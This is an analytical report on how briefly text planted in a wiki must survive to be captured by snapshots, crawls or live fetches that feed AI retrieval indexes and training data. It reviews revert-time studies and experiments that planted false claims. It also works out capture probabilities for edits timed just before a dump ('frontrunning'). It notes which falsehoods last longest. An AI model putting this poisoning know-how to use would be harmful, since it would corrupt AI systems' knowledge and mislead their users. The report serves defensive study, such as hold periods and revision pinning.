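# Revert times and snapshot timing: how briefly text planted in a wiki must survive to enter an AI index

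## How an edit on a wiki reaches an AI index

A wiki is a website whose pages visitors can edit, usually without asking anyone first. Wikipedia is the best-known example. Open editing lets in vandalism, advertising and invented facts along with good contributions, and most bad edits are live on the page until someone notices and undoes them. On Wikipedia that often takes only minutes.

Many AI systems that draw on wikis read an earlier copy of a page rather than the live version. If the page contained a false sentence when it was copied, the sentence stays in that copy even after editors fix the wiki. The harm a short-lived edit can do therefore depends on when it happens as well as on how fast editors respond.

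How long must planted text stay on a page to be copied by a scheduled snapshot of the whole wiki, by a web crawl, or by an AI assistant's live fetch? And does it help to use revision pinning, which ties each entry in an AI system's store to one stated version of a page instead of to the page's current text?

### Saving and undoing an edit

Suppose someone adds a false sentence to a wiki article about a small town and saves it. The wiki software keeps the old text and stores the changed page as a new revision with its own number and timestamp. On most pages, every visitor sees the new revision immediately, but some wikis show the public only revisions that a reviewer has approved, at least on certain pages.

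A revert is an edit that undoes an earlier one. *Research:Revert*, a guide for people who study Wikimedia's wikis, gives an example with three revisions. The first (the "reverted-to" revision) reads "This is an article", the second (the "reverted" revision) inserts the word "not", and the third (the "reverting" revision) restores the first exactly. The time to revert is the difference between the timestamps of the second and third revisions.

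Computers can easily find exact restorations because identical texts have the same checksum (a short code calculated from the text). The guide cites research by Kittur and colleagues suggesting that this method finds 94% of reverts. The method is worse at finding partial reverts, in which an editor removes only part of a bad edit.

A revert adds a new revision to the page's history and leaves the earlier ones in place. The revision with the false sentence about the town keeps its number, and anyone who requests that revision will get it.

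### Copying the page

Text leaves a wiki by several routes. The most orderly is the dump, or snapshot, a copy of a whole wiki that its operator publishes for reuse. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page offers complete copies of all its public wikis, including Wikipedia, in wikitext, the editable source of each page. It also links to snapshots of the pages as readers see them and to a service that supplies single articles on demand. The wikitext dumps now appear once a month because the foundation ended its mid-month runs, a decision recorded in *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026).

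A dump is labelled with a single date, but the copying takes time. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the English Wikipedia run lasted nearly a day in 2022. The sentence about the town enters the dump only if it is in the article when the process reaches that article.

A web crawler follows links and fetches pages at different times, and it may find the same wiki text again on other sites that have republished it. In a live fetch, the shortest route, an AI assistant opens the page while working on a user's question, so the planted text has to be on the page at that moment.

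Planted text is captured if it is live when one of these processes copies the page. The lead time is the interval between the planted edit and the copying.

### From the copy to an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model before it writes. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) lists the usual parts as a knowledge store, a retriever and a generator. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split the December 2018 dump of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The resulting searchable collection is the index. The retriever turns each question into a vector too and picks the chunks whose vectors match it best. The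 generator, a language model, then writes an answer from the question and the chosen chunks.

Xiong and Zhang (2026) document a current version of the whole route in *SimpleWikiSearch*. They start from the English Wikipedia dump of 1 June 2026. Their software strips out the link markup, leaving plain text with headings and tables, and divides 7,189,602 articles into 10,837,506 chunks. It aims for 1,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chunk and keeps sentences whole. One index stores the chunks by their words and another by their vectors. A model that gets a question about the town calls a search tool, receives a ranked list of snippets, and can open the chunk or the full article. If the false sentence about the town was in the dump, it appears there among true sentences about the same place.

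The links in the search results look like addresses on the live Wikipedia, but they open the stored copy, so a model that follows one to check a sentence finds the same sentence there. The data that Xiong and Zhang list for each chunk include the page's number and title and the chunk's position, but no revision number. The chunk alone therefore does not identify which revision it came from, though the date of the dump narrows it down.

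A captured sentence may still not reach an answer. Cleaning can remove it. Xiong and Zhang recount that the widely reused processing of the 2018 dump removed tables, infoboxes and lists. The retriever may also rank other chunks higher, or the model may not use the chunk it receives. The probabilities below cover capture alone, so they are an upper bound on the chance that a single copy passes the sentence on to an answer.

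Once a passage is in the index, though, it can strongly affect a model's answers. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same model who held each office, first with an index built from a 2016 Wikipedia dump and then with a 2018 index. With the matching index, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the other year's index, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. The experiment used honest but outdated text and a model that is small by current standards, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a planted falsehood. Still, the model's answers followed the stored copy rather than the live Wikipedia text.

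Wiki text can also enter training data, which a program uses to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers inside it. The early steps are much the same as for an index. For *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026), a project on South Slavic languages, the researchers downloaded the dumps of 1 April 2026, split them into pages, discarded pages with fewer than 80 characters and wrote the rest to a file, one page per line, for further cleaning. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, includes wikitext from the March 2025 dumps, both articles and the talk pages where editors discuss changes. After training, there is no entry to delete, and Lewis and colleagues note that a model without an index needs further training before its behaviour can change.

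### Why a revert stops at the wiki

A revert changes which revision the live page shows, but it doesn't change copies of the dump that others have already downloaded. The correction reaches an AI index only if the index's operator fetches a later copy and rebuilds or updates the affected entries.

An index can keep using an old snapshot for years. *HALT* (August 2026), a paper on when search agents should stop searching, includes an experiment that retrieves passages from a 2018 Wikipedia snapshot. Researchers have a good reason to keep old copies, since results on the same text are comparable, while a commercial service has more reason to refresh. But if the 2018 snapshot included an edit that was reverted within the hour, that edit could still be retrieved almost eight years later.

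Adding a fresh Wikipedia dump to training data also does not remove older copies of the same pages, or any bad text in them, that came from other sources. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. Three models trained on a collection called the Pile best predicted versions from around March 2020, the month of the Wikipedia dump in that collection. RedPajama best predicted versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a 2023 dump, because the data also contained older copies. Over 80% of the copies the researchers found there matched versions from before 2023, and most of those came from web crawls. They also found Wikipedia text in a collection whose makers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, because other sites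 had republished it.

### The probability of capture

The likelihood of capture depends on how long bad edits last. The survival function S(t) is the share of bad edits still live t hours after someone made them. It starts at 1 and falls as editors revert the edits. If S(1) = 0.3, then 30% of bad edits are still live after an hour.

Take first an edit timed to land a known interval d before the copying. The copy catches it if it is still live d hours later:

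P(capture, timed edit) = S(d)

Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for making an edit shortly before a predictable snapshot so that it gets copied before anyone reverts it.

Most vandals have no snapshot in mind. If snapshots come at intervals of T hours and the edit falls at a random moment between two of them, its lead time is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The probability is then the average of S over that range:

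P(capture, random moment) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt

The integral is the area under the survival curve. When every bad edit lasts less than T, this area equals the average lifetime of a bad edit, so the formula reduces to that average divided by the snapshot interval.

The third case adds a hold period H, a delay between copying a revision and accepting it, during which the operator removes anything that editors have since reverted. Carlini and colleagues propose such a delay as a defence. The planted text must now outlast the lead time and the hold together:

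P(capture, timed edit with a hold) = S(d + H)

All three formulas assume that nobody restores the text after a revert, and that editors revert as quickly just before a snapshot as at any other time.

In an invented example, five of ten bad edits last 5 minutes, three last 5 hours and two last 5 days. A snapshot comes every 30 days, or 720 hours.

| Invented edits | Time to revert | Random moment | One-hour lead | One-hour lead, one-day hold |
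|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 minutes | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 5 hours | 0.7% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 5 days | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| All ten | 25.5 hours on average | 3.5% | 50% | 20% |

Random timing gives about 3.5%, which is 25.5 hours divided by 720 hours. An hour's lead raises this to 50%, because five of the ten edits are still live after an hour. With a one-day hold added, an edit must last 25 hours, and only two of the ten do.

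If each new snapshot fully replaces the last one in the index, taking snapshots more often does not change the average time that randomly timed edits spend there. Halving the interval to 15 days doubles the probability of capture, to about 7%, but halves the time a captured edit stays in the index. Averaged over all ten edits, captured or not, planted text spends 25.5 hours in the index, the same as its average time on the wiki. When edits are made one hour before a monthly snapshot, half are captured and each stays for 30 days, so the average rises to 15 days.

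The two slowest reverts in the table, which took five days each, account for 94% of the edits' total lifetime and so for nearly all the risk from random timing. Slow reverts like these are the easiest for a study to miss. *Research:Revert* gives 48 hours as a common cutoff, adopted because editors could revert an edit years later and no study can wait that long. If a researcher applied that cutoff to the ten invented edits and averaged only the remaining reverts, the estimate for random timing would fall from 3.5% to under 0.3%. The estimate for a one-hour lead would fall only from 50% to 37.5%.

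## How long damaging edits last: revert times measured from edit histories

Researchers can use Wikipedia's page histories to measure how long bad edits lasted, without making any of their own. Studies of obvious vandalism usually find a median of a few minutes. Even with a median that short, a sizeable share of edits could last for weeks, and a monthly snapshot is most likely to copy those.

### Why the median and the mean disagree

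On 11 June 2009, Loren Cobb opened 100 random articles in the English Wikipedia. Cobb searched each article's history backward for the most recent clear case of vandalism, then read forward to find its correction. Cobb's report in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, lists 25 cases. It gives correction times for 23 of them, and nobody had corrected the other two until Cobb found them.

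The median of the 23 times is four minutes, but the mean is 5.2 days because the slowest correction took 106 days, 89% of the total. Without that edit, the mean falls below 14 hours and the median falls to three minutes.

Cobb fitted a power law to the slow end of the data. As a survival function it is

S(t) = C · t^(−α)

where C is a constant and α, which sets how quickly the curve falls, lies between about 0.25 and 0.40. Any α below 1 gives an infinite mean, because the area under the curve keeps growing however far out one measures. In practice, a sample's average then depends mostly on whether the sample happened to include a very slow case. Cobb called the mean useless for this reason and recommended the median.

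That is good advice for someone who wants to know about a typical act of vandalism. The chance of capture depends on other parts of the curve. For a randomly timed edit, what counts is the area under the curve up to the snapshot interval T. This area is finite even when the mean is not, and for Cobb's power law it gives

P(capture, random moment) ≈ S(T) / (1 − α)

The result is 1.3 to 1.7 times the share of edits that outlast a whole interval, and it does not depend on the median. For an edit timed to precede the copying, doubling the lead time lowers the probability that it survives until then by only 16% to 24%. Doubling a long hold period gives an operator a similarly small benefit.

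As a rough guide to scale, nine of Cobb's 25 cases (36%) lasted more than an hour and five (20%) more than a day. Three (12%) lasted more than 30 days, if both of the uncorrected edits were that old. With monthly snapshots, an edit made at a random time would have had about a 14% chance of being captured, and those three cases account for 88% of that chance.

The sample is very small, and the 95% confidence interval for three cases in 25 runs from about 3% to 31%. A reader pointed out in the comments that Cobb gave no ages for the uncorrected edits, which might have been only a day old. The longest correction Cobb timed took three and a half months, so the report's conclusion that some vandalism lasts for years must depend on the two uncorrected edits or on the fitted curve. The data on fast corrections have better support. In the curve that Carlini and colleagues used for their dump-poisoning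 estimate, about 35% of reverts in 2021–22 took more than 30 minutes, compared with 36% of Cobb's cases.

### Damage to readers and damage to copies

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, used far more data, 57.6 million revisions of the English Wikipedia from September 2002 to October 2006. They looked for revisions that a later editor had undone by restoring an earlier text exactly, and kept the cases where that editor's comment mentioned vandalism or showed the use of an anti-vandalism tool or bot. This left 2.1 million incidents, covering about 5% of all revisions.

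They measured how long each incident lasted in page views, since the harm to readers depends on how many people see the damage. Complete view logs for those years no longer existed, so they estimated past traffic from a month of server logs in 2007 and older totals. They found that 42% of incidents ended within one estimated view, 11% lasted beyond 100 views and 0.75% beyond 1,000. The chance that a typical view returned a damaged article was 0.37% over the whole period and 0.67% in its last month.

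Page views are the wrong weights for a dump, because a dump copies every article once, however popular it is. Priedhorsky and colleagues describe 42% of incidents as repaired essentially immediately, but if an article has one reader a day, a false sentence can stay on it for most of a day and still be counted in that group. The description fits the experience of readers, who mostly never saw the damage, but a crawler or a dump could have copied the sentence at any time that day.

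Heavy traffic does not guarantee a fast repair either. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed an article and how often they edited it. In the most-viewed incident, someone deleted all the text of the article "Message", which was then the top Google result for that word. The article stayed blank for 35 hours, during which it was viewed about 120,000 times. Editors normally changed it only about once every 19 days.

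A page that is vandalized often can also be risky to copy, even if each damaging edit is brief. In October 2006, the article "Wiki" received many damaging edits. Editors repaired most of them within minutes or hours, but more than 10% of the article's estimated 3.1 million views that month were of damaged text. If damaging edits arrive at a steady rate of r per hour and last a mean of m hours, the expected number live at any moment is r × m.

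Cobb's sample comes closer to what a dump records, because it counts every article once. Two of the 100 articles contained uncorrected vandalism on the day Cobb looked (the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%), and a copy of the wiki made that day would have included both. Giving each article equal weight is correct for estimating how much of a snapshot is damaged. It is less suited to Cobb's claim about "50% of all vandalism" because, as readers objected, sampling articles instead of edits gives too much weight to rarely vandalised pages, where corrections may be slower. Two in 100 may be too low, because Cobb stopped at the most recent clear case in each history and so would have missed an old, subtle falsehood beneath a newer prank.

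### Disputes and housekeeping in the data

The largest recent count, in xcollazo's *spike_T426469_revert_window.md* (2026), covers every kind of revert. It uses Wikimedia's edit history up to March 2026 and includes 467 million revisions, across all Wikimedia wikis, that a later edit undid by exactly restoring an earlier version. Only 55% of these revisions were reverted within 48 hours. About 30% took more than 30 days to be reverted, including 13% that took more than a year.

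Much of what these figures cover is not damage, so they are a poor measure of how long planted text survives. On 30 wikis, all of them editions of the dictionary Wiktionary, at least 96% of reverts came in a later calendar month than the edit. The English Wikipedia had 321,248 such late reverts on a single day in February 2011, which looks like automated maintenance. Bots are known to undo each other's work slowly. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, a 2018 replication study, gives a median of 62 days for one bot to revert another on articles in several languages. On the English Wikipedia, the median rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016.

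Exact matching can also misclassify good edits as damage. If a vandal restores a version of a page from years ago, every revision made since then counts as reverted. Priedhorsky and colleagues ignored reverts that reached back more than 15 revisions for this reason, while xcollazo's query has no such limit.

In articles related to the 2024 US election, editors reverted probable damage much faster than they reverted edits overall. *Essential work* (XiaoXiao-WMF, 2024) reports a study in which Wikimedia's researchers followed more than 1,000 of these articles, including those on 100 senators and 432 members of the House of Representatives. Between January and October, people made 142,538 revisions to these pages. Editors reverted 13,523 of them; the median time to revert was 92 minutes, and a quarter of the reverts took more than 19.6 hours. The researchers also examined 753 revisions that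 a revert-prediction model had given a risk score of 0.95 or more. Editors reverted 578 of these in a median time of 112 seconds, and a quarter of those reverts took more than 17 minutes.

The median revert time for all reverts is almost 50 times the median for the high-risk group. Counting ordinary disagreements as damage would have made damage on these pages seem to last much longer than it did. On other pages it could make damage seem to last less time than it does, since two people in an edit war over a matter of taste may undo each other's edits within minutes.

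Filtering by editors' comments identifies damage imperfectly. Three judges examined 676 reverted revisions for Priedhorsky and colleagues without seeing the reverting editor's comment. Most of the judges agreed with the automatic rule on 77% of the revisions it labelled as damage, and the rule found 62% of all the damage the judges identified. It found only 49% of the damage in a sample from 2003 and earlier, against 64% in one from 2006, because editors had changed how they wrote comments. Trends in labelled damage can therefore partly reflect changes in how much damage the rule detects.

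For newcomers, there is a 48-hour revert rate but no revert-time curve. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, studied new English Wikipedia editors who had asked a volunteer mentor a question. Among those who got no reply but did edit an article, other editors reverted on average about one in five of each person's article edits within 48 hours. Many of the reverted edits were probably honest mistakes. The remaining edits include both good ones and any bad ones that nobody caught within two days, and the rate doesn't distinguish between them.

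### Edits that drop out of the count

Most studies leave out false sentences that nobody notices, because these have no revert time, even though they are certain to be in the next snapshot. In the US election figures, for example, 25% of the 578 high-risk edits that editors reverted were still live after 17 minutes. Adding the 175 that were not reverted, and assuming they all stayed live, raises the share to 42%.

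That figure is an upper limit. Pablo (2025), in *Stats for election-related articles and edits (EU / India)*, describes a check of some of the unreverted US edits, which found that later edits had partly or completely removed the content of some of them without registering as reverts. The model may also have flagged some edits that were fine. The true share lies between two quite different numbers, and the revert times alone give only the lower one.

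Cutoffs remove slow reverts as well. To plan its tests of Automoderator, software that automatically reverts probable vandalism, the Wikimedia Foundation needed the median revert time before the tool was introduced. Its trial definition of vandalism covered article edits made by accounts with fewer than 15 edits, within 48 hours of the account's first edit, and reverted by a different editor within 12 hours. For another question in the Foundation's *Baseline* series, the revert limit was 24 hours, and the edits could come from anonymous editors or accounts with up to 24 edits.

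Such rules suit a test of whether a tool removes obvious vandalism faster, because they screen out many slow disagreements, but they cannot show how long the slowest reverts take. A 12-hour limit would keep 20 of Cobb's 25 cases, lower the median from four minutes to two and cut the mean from 5.2 days to 75 minutes. It would also exclude all three of the cases that accounted for most of the risk from a monthly snapshot.

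The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run analysis of revert time and number changes over time for wikidata*, on its structured database Wikidata, at first left out reverts that took more than 48 hours. A colleague at the Foundation suggested using the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times, so a single slow case affects it less than it would the ordinary mean. But the geometric mean can't replace the area under the survival curve, to which slow cases contribute in full.

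In 2025 an analyst at the Wikimedia Foundation expected that counting only reverts made within 48 hours, instead of setting no limit, would have little effect on revert rates, especially on larger wikis, where most reverts happen within that time. This may well be right for revert rates, but large wikis also have many slow reverts. In xcollazo's count, the English Wikipedia alone accounts for about 26 million of the 63 million reverts that took over a year. It is unknown how many of those undid real damage.

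### Repairs that do not restore the old text

*Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014) calls one gap in exact matching the "distant revert problem". Suppose one person adds a false claim, another improves a different paragraph, and a third then deletes only the claim. No version of the page appears twice, so a search for identical texts finds no revert. The timing of these removals can follow a very different pattern from that of exact reverts, so researchers cannot correct for them simply by scaling up the figures for exact reverts.

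Exact matching can also make the opposite error and overstate how long false text was live, as in a case from Priedhorsky and colleagues. In October 2005 a vandal replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with a false story that he was a college student and a frequent liar. Someone deleted the story the next day but forgot to restore the introduction, and the article was not fully repaired until February 2006. Exact matching would put the damage at three months, although the false text was live for about a day.

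Editors reverse about 8% to 10% of all reverts, according to a separate analysis in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Baseline* series. These reversals can restore bad text as well as good edits that were reverted by mistake. If a planted sentence is restored, it is live for longer than the time to its first revert, and the capture formulas, which assume that nobody restores it, underestimate its probability of capture.

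### What kind of text lasts

Most of the edits behind these medians were easy to spot. Three judges labelled 308 damaging incidents for Priedhorsky and colleagues, and a majority saw nonsense in 53%, offensive text in 28% and false information in 20% (an incident could have several labels). The judges often disagreed about false information, which at least one saw in 126 incidents but all three saw in only 28. In one example, someone changed the translation of the Japanese word *uchi* from "inside" to "house". Both translations are correct, but only the first fits the article, and a reader would need good Japanese to notice the error.

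Cobb thought about 84% of the 25 vandal edits in the sample looked like adolescent fooling around. Another 8% or so, two edits, seemed to come from people who wanted to leave a lasting but nearly invisible mark, such as a misspelled obscure name or a plausible wrong location. Two edits are far too few to plot a survival curve for this kind of vandalism.

West and Lee (2011), in *What Wikipedia Deletes*, studied 18,907 incidents in which administrators hid revisions from page histories during 2010 because of insults, disruption, copyright violations and similar problems. Only 42% of the incidents had occurred that year. The median incident was live on the page for about two minutes, but the median copyright violation was live for 21 days.

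Copied prose tends to read like any other encyclopedia text. Copyright incidents spanned an average of 12.5 revisions each, so people kept editing those articles while the copied passage stayed in place. A busy page history is weak evidence that anyone has checked every sentence. Plausible false sentences might last as long because they also blend in, but copyright violations are only a stand-in for them. Measuring how long false sentences last requires experiments with deliberately planted claims.

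### Bots, languages and page traffic

Cobb saw two processes in the data, in which volunteers who patrol the list of recent changes caught blatant vandalism within seconds, and ordinary readers and editors found the rest by chance over a much longer time. This is plausible, but timestamps cannot prove it. Analysts at the Wikimedia Foundation have noted that someone may happen to open a page seconds after it is vandalized, while a patroller on a small wiki may check the list of changes hours later.

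Bot outages provide a better test. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) studied four periods in the first half of 2011, each lasting days to weeks, when ClueBot NG, one of the most prolific anti-vandalism bots on the English Wikipedia, was offline. The overall time to revert almost doubled during these outages. A smaller share of the edits made in those periods was reverted at first, but others eventually got to them. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that people and other tools had taken over the bot's work, but far more slowly.

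If an outage doubled all revert times, the share of edits still live at a given late moment would rise by 19–32% under Cobb's power law. But a bot makes most of its reverts soon after an edit, so an outage presumably matters more for text that needs to last only minutes or an hour than for a subtle falsehood that the bot would have missed anyway.

When the Wikimedia Foundation listed bots of this kind, nine Wikipedias had them, including the English, Spanish, French, Russian and Romanian editions. Pablo compared how quickly edits rated as low quality were reverted in several languages during the 2024 elections. On pages about the European Parliament election, the median time was about 25 seconds in Romanian, 30 seconds in Spanish, one to two minutes in English and French, and five to six minutes in Italian, where bots reverted none of the edits. On pages about the Indian election, the median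 was three minutes in English, two hours in Hindi and one to two hours in Marathi. Bots made no reverts in Hindi or Marathi.

The share of low-quality edits that were ever reverted followed a similar pattern. It was 82% for English pages about the Indian election, 69% for Hindi and 64% for Marathi, and 62% for Italian pages about the European election. Pablo suggests that missing bots could explain the slower and less complete repairs, but they are unlikely to be the only reason. Hindi and Italian both lacked bot reverts, yet the median revert time was about 20 times longer in Hindi. On the English pages about the Indian election, ClueBot NG reverted only 10% of the low-quality edits, so people made most of the reverts. The samples are small, with 29 low-quality edits in Italian and only eight in Romanian.

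None of these studies isolates the effect of page traffic on revert time. West and Lee estimated that the median incident in their data received about 1.25 views while live, which could mean that popular pages were repaired quickly, that a large share of the damaged pages were unpopular, or both. The fast reverts on election pages are also a poor guide to quiet pages. Many people were watching the election pages, and administrators increasingly restricted who could edit them in the run-up to the US vote.

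The table gives the main results. A tail figure without a time limit refers to edits with no detected revert.

| Study | Years of edits | Edits measured | Median | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priedhorsky and colleagues | 2002–2006 | Labelled damage, English Wikipedia | 42% ended within one page view | 11% beyond 100 views |
| Cobb in The Signpost | To June 2009 | 25 cases of vandalism, English Wikipedia | 4 minutes | 20% over a day; about 12% over 30 days |
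| West and Lee | Up to 2010 (42% from 2010 itself) | Edits hidden from page histories in 2010 | 2 minutes | Median of 21 days for copyright violations |
| XiaoXiao-WMF | 2024 | All reverts, US election pages | 92 minutes | 25% over 19.6 hours |
| XiaoXiao-WMF | 2024 | High-risk edits, US election pages | 112 seconds | 25% of reverts over 17 minutes; 23% not reverted |
| Pablo | To 2024 | Low-quality edits, EU and Indian election pages | 25 seconds to 2 hours, by language | 0% to 38% not reverted |
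| Zhou and colleagues | 2021–2026 | Newcomers' article edits | No median; about 20% reverted within 48 hours | Not measured |
| xcollazo | 2001–2026 | All exact reverts, all Wikimedia wikis | Under 48 hours | 30% over 30 days; 13% over a year |

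## How long planted false claims last: experiments from 2004 to 2023

Most vandalism in the edit-history studies was easy to recognise, and editors usually removed it within minutes. But a sentence written to end up in an AI index would look like the rest of the article. A few people have planted plausible falsehoods in Wikipedia to see how long they lasted. In one test every claim was gone within three hours, while in another most remained weeks later.

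### Thirteen errors under one name

Alexander Halavais, who then taught at the State University of New York at Buffalo, ran the best-known early test in 2004. Willison (2004) linked to the result in *31st August 2004*, and The Chronicle of Higher Education described the test in 2006.

After a newspaper in Syracuse, New York, questioned whether Wikipedia was trustworthy, the blog Techdirt challenged people to add a mistake to the article about the city. One such error lasted about 90 minutes and another about 45, according to an article quoted on Wikipedia's criticisms page. Halavais then made 13 changes to 13 articles. He expected most of the errors to survive and planned to repair them after about two weeks, according to the blog post announcing the test, which CommerceNet quotes.

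Some of the 13 errors were obvious and others subtle. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* mentions a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass lived in Syracuse for four years and an invented Oscar for a Disney film. Editors removed all 13 within three hours.

With none of 13 left, the 95% confidence interval for the share surviving that long runs from 0% to 25%. This assumes that the 13 errors were discovered independently, which they probably were not. Halavais made the changes under one pseudonym, and Wikipedia lists each account's edits together, so an editor who doubted one could quickly check the rest. *Wikipedia and Worth* (Crawford, 2004) includes this kind of tracing in a list of obstacles to vandalism written by a member of Wikipedia's technical team. Readers of the blog post also knew that there were 13 errors to find. If one discovery led to all the others, the test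 is closer to a single observation than to 13.

A smaller test in the same weeks had the opposite result. In *Wikipedia != Authoritative*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, Frozen North described adding five errors over five days. Nobody corrected any of them before Frozen North removed them at the end. One commenter objected that the errors had been live for only 20 hours to five days, on articles that few people were likely to read.

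As in Halavais's test, editors acted quickly when the magazine PC Pro planted two sets of ten errors in 2007. They fixed nine of the first set within an hour. The second set was subtler and more carefully disguised, but editors still missed only two.

### Invented details about philosophers

*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) measured how often editors quickly corrected small, inaccurate changes. In November and December 2007, Magnus added invented details to articles about philosophers and counted corrections over 48 hours. Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* describes the philosophers as famous or fairly famous. Magnus tried to leave few links between the false claims.

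The raw data are public. Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists 36 claims in 35 articles. Editors reverted 15 of the claims (42%), marked three as needing a citation, and left 18 alone. In Anderson's summary, editors corrected a third to a half of the claims, with a median response time of two hours 15 minutes.

That median covers only the claims that editors dealt with. Most of the 36 outlasted the test, so the median lifetime of all the claims was more than 48 hours. A citation flag also leaves the sentence in the article, where a dump or crawler can still copy it. If flagged claims count as live, the data give these points on the survival curve:

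| Time since the edit | Claims still live | S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 of 36 | 83% |
| 6 hours | 23 of 36 | 64% |
| 24 hours | 21 of 36 | 58% |
| 48 hours | 21 of 36 | 58% |

The slowest revert came after 21 hours and nine minutes. In the remaining 27 hours editors flagged one more claim but removed none.

Tracing affected the result despite Magnus's precautions. Three editors made nine of the 15 reverts. One of them, who mostly patrolled for vandalism, removed claims about Carl Hempel, Michel de Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas in the order in which Magnus had entered them, each about 44 minutes after it appeared. Another removed three claims after about five hours. The third removed claims about John Stuart Mill and Søren Kierkegaard within ten minutes. Magnus waited about an hour and a half, then planted a second falsehood about Mill, which the same editor removed two hours later.

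An isolated false sentence leaves no such trail. Six claims were reverted after an editor had already found another one. Of the other 30, 21 (70%) were still live at 48 hours. This may overstate how often isolated claims survive, since editors might have found some of the six anyway.

The wording of a claim may have mattered too. Editors removed a story about Hegel running naked through a house but left a dull remark that parts of George Berkeley's drafts had been lost. But an invented fatal duel also stayed in the article on Salomon Maimon for the full 48 hours.

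Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the study and found "surprisingly similar results", although much had changed in between. ClueBot NG, for example, did not exist in 2007. In *It took me years to write it*, a blog post about the new paper, Magnus recalls a talk in which Jim Hendler pointed out that Wikipedia had changed its culture and practices to address some early worries about it.

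The most likely explanation is that the newer tools mainly catch crude damage, which these claims did not resemble. But a moderate improvement could also have gone unnoticed, because with 36 claims in each test, a rise in the share removed from 42% to 55% could easily occur by chance.

### Falsehoods left for weeks

Gregory Kohs, a critic of Wikipedia, left false claims in place for much longer. Kolbe (2015), in *UK political editing; hoaxes; net neutrality*, calls his test a "breaching experiment", which means deliberately breaking a social rule to see how people react. Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist [Read Responsibly]*, quotes Kohs's own report that he planted misinformation in 30 articles over months. The misinformation lasted for weeks or months in 63% of cases, or about 19 articles.

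Other accounts give 31 articles and report that about half of the errors remained after two months. The difference of one article hardly matters. Both percentages can be right, because some claims could have lasted several weeks but disappeared before two months had passed.

Kohs's examples were odder than most of Magnus's. One was that Ecuadorian students in three-piece suits led hiking tours of the Galápagos Islands. Another was that inflammation hurts because the body releases rhyolite, a volcanic rock. These two and a third, about an early machine for making paper bags, stayed up for more than six weeks, and readers viewed them over 125,000 times altogether. Evidently, a false claim can last without being very plausible, as long as it reads like an encyclopedia sentence.

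### Why the results differ

| Test | Claims | How long the claims could stay | Still live | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halavais, 2004 | 13 | Two weeks planned; all gone in 3 hours | 0% | 0–25% |
| Frozen North, 2004 | 5 | 20 hours to 5 days | 100% | 48–100% |
| Magnus, 2007 | 36 | 48 hours | 58% | 41–74% |
| Kohs, 2015 | 30 | Months | 63% after weeks or months | 44–80% |

If each claim counts as a separate observation, chance alone can't explain the gap between Halavais's result and the others. Tracing, in which finding one false claim helps an editor find another, could explain much of it. Halavais's errors came from one account and appeared together, while Magnus's had weaker links and Kohs's test ran for months. Tracing also makes the intervals in the table too narrow, because they assume that editors find each claim independently.

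The tests also stopped at different times. Frozen North's claims might have vanished on the sixth day, and Magnus's 18 untouched claims in the third week. A test shows only that such claims lasted at least as long as the observation, so statisticians call their lifetimes censored. Kohs's 63% and Magnus's 58% describe survival at times weeks apart, even though the figures are similar.

The effect of page traffic is harder to judge. Anderson reports that in Magnus's study, corrections took about twice as long on articles that were not high-profile. Yet false claims about Bertrand Russell, René Descartes, Friedrich Nietzsche and Immanuel Kant all survived, while those about the less famous Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green were removed. One editor made both removals in a run of three, so they reflect the editor tracing one false claim to others more than the popularity of the pages.

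Kohs's three examples each had up to about 1,000 views a day, if their total views were spread evenly over six weeks. Many people saw these claims without correcting them. Readers may not have known that a claim was false, or may have noticed and done nothing, so the number of views is a poor measure of how many people were checking.

### Objections to planting falsehoods

Critics objected to these tests from the start. CommerceNet admired how quickly Wikipedia had repaired itself but called vandalising it for a test "a terrible idea". Crawford thought it mattered quite a bit that Halavais had fully intended to remove the changes. In a letter in Silicon Valley Watcher's *a reader writes internet research ethics org appoints a wikipedia vandal*, a reader complained that Halavais had since become a vice president of the Association of Internet Researchers, which the reader said presents itself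 as an authority on research ethics.

Promising to clean up is a weak defence when many people read a claim before it is removed, and Kohs could not keep that promise. After he had repaired eight of the 30 articles, an administrator blocked his account. Another editor then began restoring the falsehoods, reasoning that any edit by a blocked user should be undone.

Planted claims can also spread beyond Wikipedia. Kolbe mentions an invented story about the origin of the butterfly swimming stroke that spread from Wikipedia to a newspaper. A false claim left up for two months is likely to enter at least one monthly dump, so an experiment of that length can cause the contamination it is meant to measure.

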